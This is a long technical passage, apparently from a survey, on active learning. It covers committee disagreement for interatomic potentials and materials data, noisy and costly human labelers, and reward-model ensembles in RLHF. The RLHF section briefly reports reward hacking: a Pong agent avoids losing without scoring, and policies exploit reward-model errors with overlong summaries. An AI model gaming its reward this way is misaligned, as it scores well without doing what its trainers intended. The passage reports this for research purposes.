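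Smith and colleagues measured how well disagreement finds errors. They divided the spread of the five predicted energies by the square root of the number of atoms, and set a threshold that would catch 98% of large errors on a test set. Out of every 1,000 configurations, about 260 had large errors. The threshold selected 580, including 255 of those 260, so more than half the selected calculations were for configurations without a large error. The researchers counted an error as large if any one of the five networks was far off. Because networks that differ widely cannot all be right, this definition makes disagreement look somewhat better at finding errors than the error of the average prediction would.

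### Committees against random selection in 2026

According to Chepkasov and colleagues, the field has no standard way to show that active learning beats a well-chosen random or diversity-based baseline. They also report that committee disagreement was only weakly and unreliably related to the true error in several recent comparisons.

In *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs*, Varga-Umbrich, Surana and colleagues (2026) compared active learning methods for machine-learned interatomic potentials (MLIPs) on chemical reactions. Their data came from Transition1x, a collection of DFT energies and forces for configurations along reaction pathways. They built three pools of about 1,700, 4,200 and 5,700 configurations, each from five randomly chosen reactions. Every method started from the same pretrained network and added five labels per round. A fixed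 test set contained 35 configurations from each reaction.

Each committee had three members, all fine-tuned from the pretrained network on the same labels in different random orders. One version selected configurations by the spread of predicted energies and another by the spread of predicted forces. The table gives averages over the three pools, with two runs per pool. The summed errors are totals of the test error over all rounds, and lower numbers are better. The last row shows a method without a committee, explained below.

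| Selection | Summed energy error | Summed force error | Final energy error (meV) | Final force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 648 | 6,490 | 6.3 | 111.8 |
| Committee, energy spread | 623 | 6,637 | 3.5 | 82.5 |
| Committee, force spread | 951 | 5,496 | 8.0 | 67.7 |
| Gradient similarity | 253 | 3,078 | 2.8 | 40.0 |

Selecting by energy spread gave a summed force error 2% higher than random selection, a small difference for so few runs, but a lower final force error. Selecting by force spread reduced the summed force error by 15% but raised the summed energy error by 47%. This can happen because forces depend only on how the energy changes from one configuration to the next, so a network can predict forces correctly even when its energies for a whole reaction are too high or too low.

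The committee's spread was only weakly correlated with the actual error in each pool. Starting all members from the same pretrained network may have made them too similar, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Varga-Umbrich and colleagues also trained committees from scratch with different random weights. Their summed energy error was 49% higher than with random selection, and their summed force error was 18% higher. A committee of three also gives only a rough estimate of spread. If the predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about half its true value.

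On three larger sets of reactions, with 150 new labels per round, the energy committee took 13% fewer rounds on average than random selection to reach the same root-mean-square force error, which gives extra weight to large errors. But it took 13% more rounds to reach the same average energy error.

Bi, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Full-data accuracy with fewer labels*, found a clear advantage for committees over random selection. They started with a network trained on 1,000 configurations of liquid water and let each method choose from 1,140 configurations of ice. After 50 labels, the typical energy error was about 2.2 meV per atom with the committee and 11.9 with random selection. On the worst 1% of the test set, the errors were 9.8 and 103.7.

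The pool probably explains much of this success. The starting network had not been trained on ice, and the pool contained several forms of ice with very different densities. A random sample can easily include too few examples of one form, whereas a committee can pick out that form because its members disagree about it. By contrast, all the configurations in each of Varga-Umbrich and colleagues' small pools came from the same five reactions.

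### Selection without a committee

Bi and colleagues also tested an uncertainty score computed from the last-layer features of a single network. The score is high when an atom's features differ from those in the training data in directions where the training data vary little. After 100 labels, this method's energy error was about 1.7 meV per atom, compared with 2.3 for the committee and 1.3 for a network trained on all 3,955 available configurations. Training only one network is a large advantage with big pretrained models, because each committee member requires its own fine-tuning run.

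In another experiment, the single-network score revealed an error that ordinary checks missed. A pretrained model simulating a salt solution kept a lithium ion 0.53 Å from an oxygen atom, when the normal distance is 1.97 Å. The simulation was stable, and fine-tuning on random configurations from it gave low validation errors, but five of nine fine-tuned models still had the fault. The score was far higher for the trapped ions than for most other atoms. A committee of identical copies of the pretrained model would have shown no disagreement.

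Varga-Umbrich and colleagues' gradient similarity also uses a pretrained network. For each configuration, they calculate how the predicted energy would change if they slightly altered each of 1,920 weights. Two configurations are similar if these lists of changes point in nearly the same direction. The method then selects the configuration with the highest remaining variance:

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k

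Here k(x, x) is the similarity of x to itself, which is 1. The vector k holds its similarities to the labeled configurations, the matrix K holds their similarities to one another, and λ is a small constant. With one labeled configuration and a negligible λ, a candidate with similarity 0.9 has a variance of 0.19, and one with similarity 0.1 has a variance of 0.99. After each selection, the method recalculates the variances, so a near-duplicate of a configuration already in the batch has a low variance.

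This rule cut the summed force error to less than half that of random selection, but it depends on a good measure of similarity. With SOAP, a standard geometric description of atomic surroundings, it did worse than random selection. The rule also requires a table of similarities between all pairs of candidates. The table fits on one graphics processor for 10,000 configurations but not for 100,000, and DP-GEN explored 25 million configurations for copper.

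Another approach is to broaden the simulation that produces the candidates, since no acquisition rule can select a configuration that the simulation never reaches. *Enhanced Representation-Based Sampling for the Efficient Generation of Datasets* (2026) does this for liquid water. Its method and an ordinary active learning run both had 115 training configurations after ten rounds, but its method gave lower force errors throughout.

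*Machine-Learned Potentials by Active Learning from Organic Crystal Structure Prediction Landscapes* compares always labeling the most uncertain candidates with going through candidates in random order and labeling any whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Always labeling the most uncertain candidates took fewer labels on average to finish, but produced a potential with higher average errors.

### Properties that nobody targeted

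Materials data often outlast the project that funded them, and later users may want to predict a different property. In *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives*, Espinosa Castañeda, Dale and colleagues (2026) tested how selection by committee affects such data. They used four DFT collections with three properties per material: band gap, stiffness under compression, and formation energy. Their committee consisted of a random forest and an XGBoost model, both built from decision trees. It selected materials by disagreement about one property, adding 1% of the available data per round.

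Over the whole run, the random forest's error on the chosen property was 6.64% lower than with random selection, but its error on the other two was 2.33% higher on average. Adding random noise to the disagreement scores raised the gain on the chosen property to 7.84% and cut the loss on the others to 0.23%. The most dependable method looked for batches with high disagreement whose materials differed from one another and from those already labeled. It did worse than random selection on the other properties in only 20 of 120 cases, and never by more than 3.2%.

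Diversity mattered more on a fifth collection, of laboratory measurements on materials that convert heat into electricity. Many of these materials differ only in small amounts of added elements, so they have nearly the same descriptions but can have very different properties. When the committee selected for three properties at once, XGBoost's error on them was only 0.52% lower than with random selection, while the methods that included diversity improved on random selection by more than 10%. Espinosa Castañeda and colleagues explain that disagreement alone kept selecting from the same groups of similar materials. Unlike the DFT results, these labels also contain experimental noise, which may partly explain the small gain.

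## Human labelers who err, tire and charge different prices

Human labelers make mistakes, get tired and sometimes decline to answer, and a specialist may charge many times what a generalist does. A DFT calculation, by contrast, gives the same label every time at a predictable cost. The problems with human labelers are worst on the items a disagreement rule selects, which are often borderline, unusual or badly described.

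A labeler's mistakes reduce the information a label provides. When half the committee is certain of "yes" and half of "no", a label that is right with probability q provides 1 − H(q) bits, where H is the binary entropy. That is one bit if the label is sure to be right, 0.71 at 95% accuracy and only 0.03 at 60%. If the members instead split 90 to 10 on an item that the labeler gets right 95% of the time, its label provides 0.30 bits. A rule based only on disagreement would pass over this item for an evenly split one that the labeler gets right 60% of the time, even though that label provides a tenth as much information.

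### Questions that models could not learn

Some disputed items teach a model nothing even when their labels are right. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) studied this in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture. It tested eight selection methods, including BALD, with five models on four collections. Two collections were small, with 20 possible answers and about 4,000 to 5,000 questions each, and the others had about 400,000 and 900,000 questions. The models started with labels for between 5% and 50% of the pool, and each round added another 10%.

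None of the methods consistently beat random selection, and some did worse. To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded the probability it assigned to each question's correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the questions, this probability stayed low throughout. The active learning methods selected many of these questions in the early rounds and moved to easier ones only as these ran low.

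The researchers examined 100 of these questions from each of the two large collections, and all of them fell into a few recognizable groups. Some required the model to read text in the picture, such as the first word on a black car. Others required several steps of reasoning or outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol. Still others were underspecified, like "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things.

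When the researchers removed half the pool, mostly questions of this kind, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random selection. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped least. But they needed every label in the pool to identify these questions, so nobody could use this filter to decide what to label.

All the labels came from existing collections, so the experiment measured what models fail to learn, not what people get wrong, which can be different. Almost anyone can read a word on a car, and a model that reads text in images could learn from the answer. A question about an obscure symbol may need a specialist. For the shelf question, a second labeler may give a different answer that is equally right, so it is better to rewrite the question.

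### Choosing an item and a labeler together

Standard active learning assumes a single oracle that is always right, always answers and charges a flat price or none. Donmez and Carbonell (2008) dropped these assumptions in *Proactive learning*, where the algorithm chooses an item and a labeler together, weighing the label's expected value against its cost.

Donmez and Carbonell treated each complication separately. Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, combined them into one problem. Let V be the value of the information from a chosen pair of item x and labeler o, C(x, o) the price, and β the budget. The objective is to

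maximize the expected sum of V over the chosen pairs, subject to Σ C(x, o) ≤ β

Their algorithm ranks the pairs by

U(x, o) = P(answers) · P(correct) · V(x) / C(x, o)

Suppose a generalist charges $2 and always answers, while a specialist charges $30 and answers 90% of the time. The committee is evenly split on two items, so V is 1 for both, but people find one easy and the other hard. The last column of the table replaces P(correct) with the information formula above.

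| Item | Labeler | Accuracy | U per dollar | Bits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Generalist | 90% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Easy | Specialist | 99% | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Hard | Generalist | 60% | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Hard | Specialist | 95% | 0.029 | 0.021 |

The generalist scores higher on both measures for the easy item. For the hard item, the generalist's U is still ten times the specialist's, but the specialist scores higher on the information measure. U is misleading here because a labeler who flips a coin still gets half credit. On yes-or-no questions, a buyer who uses U would send the hardest items to the labelers least able to answer them.

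Both measures also require the probabilities in advance. A laboratory may guarantee them in a contract. Otherwise, Wray and Zilberstein spend part of the budget on a few typical items. They assume that a labeler who declines one item will probably decline similar ones, which they call a strong assumption. Their algorithm then plans the sequence of purchases while tracking how many labels so far are probably wrong. It matched or beat Donmez and Carbonell's methods in five scenarios, each on two data sets.

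Labelers' reliability can also change. *Cost-Accuracy Aware Adaptive Labeling for Active Learning* (2021) cites research showing that the relationship between pay and quality varies over time and across tasks, so a labeler's past accuracy may not predict their current accuracy well.

### A second opinion or a new item

Buying several cheap opinions is another way to deal with mistakes. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when this pays. If each of 2N + 1 labelers is independently right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is

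q = Σᵢ₌₀ᴺ C(2N+1, i) · p^(2N+1−i) · (1 − p)^i

where i counts the wrong labels and C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to choose which labelers are wrong. With three labelers this is 3p² − 2p³.

| Accuracy of one labeler | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.9997 |
| 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.988 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 |
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 |

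Two extra labels raise the majority's accuracy by almost ten percentage points when each labeler is right 80% of the time, but by less than five when each is right 60% of the time. Matching three of the more accurate labelers would take about 39 of the less accurate ones. When labelers are right less than half the time, as when most people share a misconception, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. Repeated labeling therefore helps least on the hardest items, which are often the ones a committee selects. In the earlier example, $30 would buy 15 generalist labels for the hard item, and their majority would be right 79% of the time, compared with 95% for an answer from the specialist.

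A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best labeler. If three labelers err independently and are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so the buyer would do better with the best labeler alone.

The money for a second label on an old example could instead buy a first label on a new one. Sheng and colleagues compared these options by training decision trees to sort mushroom descriptions into two classes. With 100 labeled examples and 60% accurate labels, relabeling old examples improved the classifier more per label than labeling new ones. With 50 examples and 80% accurate labels, new examples were better. New examples help most while the classifier is still improving quickly with more data. Once that improvement slows, label errors limit the classifier more.

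These comparisons treat unlabeled items as free. If obtaining an item costs three times as much as labeling it once, an item with five labels costs only twice as much as an item with one. When labelers were right 60% of the time, taking the majority of five labels per item gave better classifiers than buying one label per item for the same money on 11 of 12 data sets, and tied on the other.

Sheng and colleagues also asked which items to relabel. Relabeling those whose existing labels conflict, the obvious choice, did worse than giving every item the same number of labels. If labelers are 60% accurate, an item with 600 positive and 400 negative labels is almost certainly positive, yet under this rule it keeps getting relabeled. An item with three identical labels is never relabeled, although those labels are wrong 23% of the time if both answers were equally likely to begin with.

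The most accurate method relabeled items when the existing labels left doubt about the correct label and the average prediction of ten decision trees was close to 50%. Accuracy averaged 79.5% over the 12 data sets with this method, compared with 78.8% when using only the trees' uncertainty, 76.4% when using only doubt about the labels, and 73.7% when relabeling all items equally.

The researchers created all these errors by flipping correct labels at random, independently each time and with the same probability for every item. Real labelers make more mistakes on hard items and often make the same ones, so repeated labeling probably helps less than these figures suggest.

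### A resident and a physician

In *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015) consider a medical resident who labels images cheaply but makes mistakes, and a physician whose labels are expensive but treated as correct. Their algorithm needs labels only for images in the disagreement region. For each such image, a second classifier predicts whether the resident and the physician would give different labels. If it predicts a difference, the physician labels the image; otherwise the resident does.

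This second classifier, the difference classifier, can send the physician an image that the resident would have labeled correctly, which only wastes money, or it can miss a real difference, which puts a wrong label into the training data. If it keeps missing differences in the same kind of image, the final rule will be wrong on those images too. The algorithm therefore strictly limits missed differences and, within that limit, sends the physician as few images as possible. Each time it halves its target error, it trains a new difference classifier, using only images drawn from the current disagreement region and labeled by both people.

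With probability at least 1 − δ, the final rule's error is within ε of the best in the class, measured against the physician's labels. For linear separators on a sphere in d dimensions, the number of physician labels is at most on the order of

d · max(g/ν, 1) · (ν²/ε² + 1) + d^1.5 · (1 + ν/ε)

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here ν is the error of the best rule, and g is the share of all images that a difference classifier with no missed differences would send to the physician. The second term is the cost of training the difference classifier. Without the resident, the bound is d^1.5 · (1 + ν²/ε²).

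With d = 100, ν = 5%, ε = 0.5% and g = 10%, the physician labels about 31,000 images instead of 101,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The reduction grows toward fivefold as ε shrinks, because the number of labels needed to train the difference classifier rises more slowly than the rest.

In the worst case, using the resident saves no physician labels. If the resident's mistakes are concentrated near the boundary between the two classes, as is likely for human labelers, the algorithm saves physician labels early on, but the disagreement region then shrinks toward that boundary. Eventually the difference classifier predicts a difference for every image in the region, and the physician labels them all.

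The method also does poorly when the resident's mistakes are random, because no classifier can predict them. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) removes the assumption that a good difference classifier exists. Its algorithm evaluates the weak labeler as it runs and doesn't need to know the labeler's accuracy in advance.

### Labelers who decline to answer

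*Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) shows that an unanswered request, which proactive learning treats as wasted, can be informative. If a labeler says "I don't know" more often near the decision boundary, the learner can use a rise in the rate of such answers to locate the boundary.

For the sorted list, the algorithm repeatedly requests labels a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the undecided interval. Suppose the labeler answers 90% of the time at item 256 but only 40% of the time at item 512. The cutoff must be closer to 512, so the algorithm can discard everything below 256. It also compares the labels themselves in the same way, and uses whichever comparison becomes statistically reliable first.

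Suppose that at a distance of 1% of the list from the cutoff, a labeler answers one request in ten and is right in 55% of those answers. Distinguishing this accuracy from chance takes on the order of 100 answers, and therefore 1,000 requests. If both rates rise with the square root of the distance from the cutoff, Yan and colleagues' method needs only on the order of ten requests to locate the cutoff to within 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. In general, to locate the cutoff to within a fraction ε of the list, the method reduces the number of requests from ε^(−α−2β) to ε^(−α), where α describes how quickly the labeler's willingness to answer rises with distance from the cutoff and β describes how quickly accuracy rises.

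Abstentions help locate the boundary only if their rate changes near it. If a labeler declines 68% of requests at every point between 20% and 40% of the way through the list, the abstentions don't show where in that range the boundary lies, and the algorithm has to rely on the labels.

The method also assumes that repeated requests get independent answers. People remember what they said, so in practice the requests would have to go to different people or use slightly different items. A "can't tell" option is still worth including, because if labelers must answer yes or no, their uncertainty goes unrecorded and some guesses enter the data as labels.

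### Asking for a counterexample

All these methods still choose which items a labeler sees. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) adds a request in which a person is given the learner's surviving rules and looks for an item that all of them get wrong. Disagreement would never have selected such an item, because the rules agree on it. One of the paper's examples is an editor who looks for hate speech that a filter missed. In the interval problem, one quick search by someone who knows the subject can replace the long run of labels needed to find the first acceptable item.

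Beygelzimer and colleagues' algorithm, LARCH, starts with a very simple class, such as one containing only the rule that nothing is acceptable, and queries a person for a counterexample. If the person finds one, the class is too simple, so LARCH moves to a richer one. It then runs CAL, Cohn and colleagues' algorithm, to settle the remaining disagreements, and queries for another counterexample. If the person finds none, LARCH runs CAL again with half the tolerated error, until that error reaches ε.

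When some rule in these classes is always right, LARCH needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, where k is the position of the simplest class containing such a rule and ε is the tolerated error. With three acceptable bands and a tolerated error of 0.1%, that is about 13 searches. The number of labels grows only with k and powers of log(1/ε).

The guarantee depends on the person finding a counterexample whenever one exists. LARCH treats a failed search as proof that no shared error remains, but the person may have looked in the wrong place. Search works well when people know what the missing items look like, as with hate speech, and is much less reliable for mistakes nobody has thought of.

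### Seconds, fatigue and prices

The number of labels can be a poor measure of an expert's time. In their word-judging task, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also timed richer requests than a single label. They then used simulated labelers to estimate how many answers a classifier needs to reach 75% accuracy. The last column multiplies the time per answer by the number of answers.

| Request | Time per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
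|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking needs the fewest answers, but picking takes slightly less total time. Choosing each request by the expected bits of information per second cut total time by more than 57% compared with ordinary labeling. The timing model uses only the kind of request and the number of words, so it assigns the same time to an ambiguous word as to an obvious one. If disputed words take longer, a method that selects them saves less time than it appears to.

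Fatigue could have a similar effect, because active learning removes the easy items that would otherwise give an expert rest. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning Using a Mood and Fatigue-Aware Recommender System* (Mortágua, 2025) simulated labelers whose mood and fatigue changed during the day and assigned each item to the person predicted to do best. This reduced labeling errors compared with choosing labelers by past accuracy alone, but the classifier's accuracy improved less. The simulation assumed that fatigue lowers performance by 2% or 4%, so it does not show how much fatigue affects real experts.

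Prices can also vary from item to item. Huang and Pinson (2025), in *How to Purchase Labels?*, study a buyer who knows the characteristics of many houses but must pay each seller to learn what a house sold for. A bagged committee of linear regressions selects the house whose predicted price varies most. The buyer's rule is to buy the label if

φ · l ≥ η

where l is the reduction in the model's error, φ is what one unit of reduction is worth to the buyer, and η is the lowest price the seller will accept. If φ is £1,000 and the label reduces the error by 0.02, it is worth £20. With a seller who wants £15, any price between £15 and £20 suits both.

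The buyer can calculate l only after seeing the label, so one option is to set the price afterwards, according to how much the label improves the model. If the seller sets a fixed price instead, the buyer sometimes pays for a label that doesn't help. On data about house prices and energy use, Huang and Pinson report that their method produced better models with fewer labels than buying at random or buying the cheapest labels first.

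A medical opinion can't be checked against a record the way a sale price can. If experts were paid according to how much their answers improved a model, they would earn nothing for correctly confirming what it already predicts well, which could encourage them to look for reasons to disagree.

### Experts who disagree for good reasons

Most of these methods assume that each item has one right label and that disagreement among people is noise. Sheng and colleagues quote a study in which no two of five experts agreed on more than 65% of diagnoses. The study suggested that this might reflect differences between the sites where the experts had gained their experience. If so, each expert could be right about the patients at one site, and a majority vote would be wrong for some patients.

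Suppose 55% of qualified physicians follow one guideline and 45% follow another, and the two give different answers for a certain kind of case. A random panel of three backs the first guideline 57% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so 84% of the time. The larger panel is more consistent, but its answer shows only which guideline is more popular.

Selection by committee hides the conflict in a different way. As labels from both groups accumulate, every model learns to predict about 55% for these cases. The models then agree, so the mutual information is close to zero and the algorithm stops sending such cases to labelers. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what a randomly chosen physician would say, but it is a serious failure if a hospital has to decide how to treat these patients.

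How to handle disagreement between experts depends on why they differ. If they have different information about the case, they should share it before anyone votes. If the question is ambiguous, someone should rewrite it. If they follow different standards, the data should record who gave each label so that a model can learn each standard separately. Whoever is responsible for the decision then has to choose between the standards.

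When the reason for labelers' disagreement is unknown, keeping all the labels is safer than storing only the majority's answer. Sheng and colleagues tested a version of this that trains on a weighted copy of the item for each distinct label it has received. When labelers were 60% accurate, this method did at least as well as majority voting and usually better, but at 80% it had no advantage.

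## Early human-feedback experiments: ensembles of reward models, 2017 to 2024

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, but for many tasks nobody can write a good formula for the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in busy traffic. It also notes that agents often find ways to score well without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's judgments. RLHF later became a standard part of training language models, but the paper that researchers often cite as its starting point used simulated robots and Atari games.

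### From comparisons to a reward

In that paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes side by side:

1. The policy, the network that chooses the agent's actions, learns to maximize the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. The algorithm picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior. A person chooses the better clip, calls them a tie, or answers "can't tell".
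3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, except the "can't tell" answers.

They used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. To learn from a comparison, the reward model needs a rule that turns rewards into a predicted choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula. If R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards in clip A, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / ( exp R(A) + exp R(B) )

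Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. Because people sometimes choose the wrong clip even when the other is clearly better, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers are random, which caps every prediction at 95%. For language models the formula is the same, but R is a single score for a whole response to a prompt.

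### Three reward models and ten candidate pairs

Christiano and colleagues used bagging to train an ensemble of three reward models. The algorithm drew ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair it sent to a person. Each reward model predicted the probability that a person would prefer the first clip, and the algorithm sent the pairs for which these probabilities had the highest variance. For example, predictions of 90%, 50% and 10% have 16 times the variance of 60%, 50% and 40%.

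This acquisition rule is closely related to BALD. When the members' predictions differ only slightly, the mutual information is about

variance / ( 2 · p̄ · (1 − p̄) ) nats

where p̄ is the average prediction. The same variance is therefore worth 2.8 times as much information when the average is 90% as when it is 50%, but the variance rule ranks the two pairs equally.

Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with randomly chosen pairs to test whether selecting by variance helped. A simulated labeler, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, supplied 700 labels per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. In some tasks, selecting by variance did worse than selecting at random. Gleave and Irving (2022) wrote in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that selecting by variance helped in around three-quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues called their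 rule a crude approximation and suggested choosing queries by the expected value of the information they would provide. The simulated labeler never made mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show how well the rule would work with human error.

They also tested when to collect the labels. If all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so its rallies went on indefinitely. No acquisition rule could have prevented this by choosing better early clips, because the agent had not yet started to behave that way.

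In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues stopped using the ensemble to select clips. They chose clips at random for all nine games because the ensemble's uncertainty estimates had not improved on random selection and had slowed updates to the reward model.

Halving the number of labels for an Atari game would also have saved only about $18. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

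### Simulated robots and fallible teachers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for learning from comparisons in which the simulated labelers, or teachers, have realistic faults. It has two walking tasks, two tasks for a robot arm, and six teachers:

- one always prefers the clip with the higher true reward
- one chooses at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities
- one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time
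- one skips pairs in which neither clip shows good behavior
- one calls close pairs a tie
- one gives more weight to the end of each clip

The second teacher is most like the human labelers who err on borderline items. It is wrong 38% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.5 and 2% of the time when they differ by 4. The third teacher is equally likely to be wrong about obvious and close pairs.

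On a task with a four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues compared six selection rules, with ten runs of each. Selecting pairs by disagreement among three reward models, or by the entropy of a single model's prediction, beat random selection. Choosing pairs that covered a wide range of behavior did no better than random, and combining coverage with either uncertainty rule was worse than using uncertainty alone. With the teacher who could declare ties, the two uncertainty rules led to more ties than the other rules, but the robot still walked better. A tie is informative when the models predicted a clear preference, because it shows that the two rewards should be about equal.

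Wrong answers from teachers were a bigger problem. Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms with disagreement sampling, and both often did poorly with the second and third teachers. Selecting better pairs doesn't solve this, because a wrong label on an informative pair also has a large effect on the reward model.

Disagreement also outperformed random selection in other simulated tests. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) used an ensemble of seven reward models and measured how often the learned reward ranked new pairs correctly. On one task, accuracy after ten rounds of queries was 88.1% with disagreement and 84.1% with random selection. Dropout reached 88.4% or 89.3%, depending on the scoring formula.

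*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) varied how many random comparisons the reward models for a simulated running robot received before active selection began. Choosing comparisons by disagreement beat choosing them at random with 25, 50 and 100 initial comparisons, and the advantage was largest with 50. The paper suggests that 25 were too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement was informative, while 100 were enough to learn a good reward without active selection.

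Training a reward model to predict how its environment behaves can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) still chose comparisons by disagreement among three networks, but first trained the networks to predict what happens after each action, which requires no labels. On a walking task with 50 comparisons, this raised performance from 21% to 66% of what an agent trained on the true reward achieved. Without the extra training, it took 500 comparisons to reach 74%.

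### Reddit summaries: no gain over random selection

Comparing texts takes much longer than comparing clips. Gleave and Irving assume that comparing two summaries takes five minutes, so 100,000 comparisons would take one person four years. They therefore tested whether an ensemble could reduce the number of comparisons needed to train a reward model for summaries of Reddit posts.

Their data came from earlier work in which people had compared pairs of automatically written summaries. The training set held 92,858 comparisons and the test set 50,719. Each member of the ensemble began as a copy of the same 417-million-parameter pretrained language model. The researchers replaced its final layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a reward, then trained the whole network on the comparisons. For each member, every comparison was equally likely to count double or be left out. The members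 therefore started with different final layers and trained on different data, but shared the same pretraining.

At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label of one, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried two rules that use the ensemble:

- Maximum variance selects the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities vary most, much like the 2017 rule.
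- Thompson sampling picks one member at random and selects the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward. Over many steps, different members get to choose.

They also tried selecting the comparison for which the model's prediction was closest to 50%. None of the three rules gave significantly higher accuracy than random selection, either on the Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles, which the training data did not include. With five runs per method, they could have missed a small gain. There was also little accuracy to gain, because a model of the same size trained on the full data set agreed with the human labels on only about 62% of the Reddit test comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

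Gleave and Irving suspect that label noise is a problem for the single-model rule, since people often disagree about which summary is better. Measuring variance across an ensemble is supposed to avoid this problem.

To test whether the variance measured epistemic uncertainty, the researchers needed to know the true probability of each answer. They trained one model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn at random with those probabilities. For each comparison, they calculated the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the true probability, and checked whether the comparisons with the largest errors also had the highest variance.

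The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and rose to 0.36 with 42, the best result in any of the tests. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation. The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated on the human data. When the ensemble gave its prediction a 70% probability of being correct, it was correct about 70% of the time. An ensemble can therefore predict its overall error rate accurately even when disagreement among its members is a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

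### Many copies of one pretrained model

Gleave and Irving think the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning works with few labels because the network stays close to what it already learned, which also limits how much the members can differ. They suggest pretraining several language models separately, or building uncertainty into pretraining. Their experiments did not test this explanation, and they list other possibilities, including that random selection is unusually strong on this task. The selection rules also had to choose among existing pairs of summaries, and writing new pairs might have produced more informative comparisons.

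*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested part of the explanation by pretraining the same kind of language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, as Gleave and Irving had supposed.

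Greater diversity did not eliminate shared errors. In one example, all the reward models gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Shared errors are especially harmful in RLHF, because the policy learns to produce whatever the reward models overrate. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers, and those trained to summarize wrote summaries that were too long. The variance rule would rarely select such responses for human labeling. Eisenstein and colleagues used their ensembles to score responses rather than to choose comparisons for labeling, so it remained unknown whether separate pretraining would have made active learning work. There is some reason to doubt it, since the committees for chemical reactions did worse than random selection even when trained from scratch.

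When the right answer is known, one can look for confident errors directly. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) did this for reward models that judge solutions to mathematics problems. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions selected for labeling, 80% were those it scored highest among the ones with a wrong final answer. The paper estimates that this required about 2.6 times fewer labels than uniform selection. A larger reward model supplied the labels, so the test did not involve human error. The method works without a committee but requires an answer key, which summaries don't have.

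In 2026, much larger experiments tested how to choose comparisons for language models. One of them, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* by Asghari, Chute and colleagues, measured uncertainty with an epistemic neural network.

### Finding mislabeled comparisons

An ensemble can also check existing human labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* with a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. They cite earlier findings that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on only about 63% of comparisons, and OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another on about 73%.

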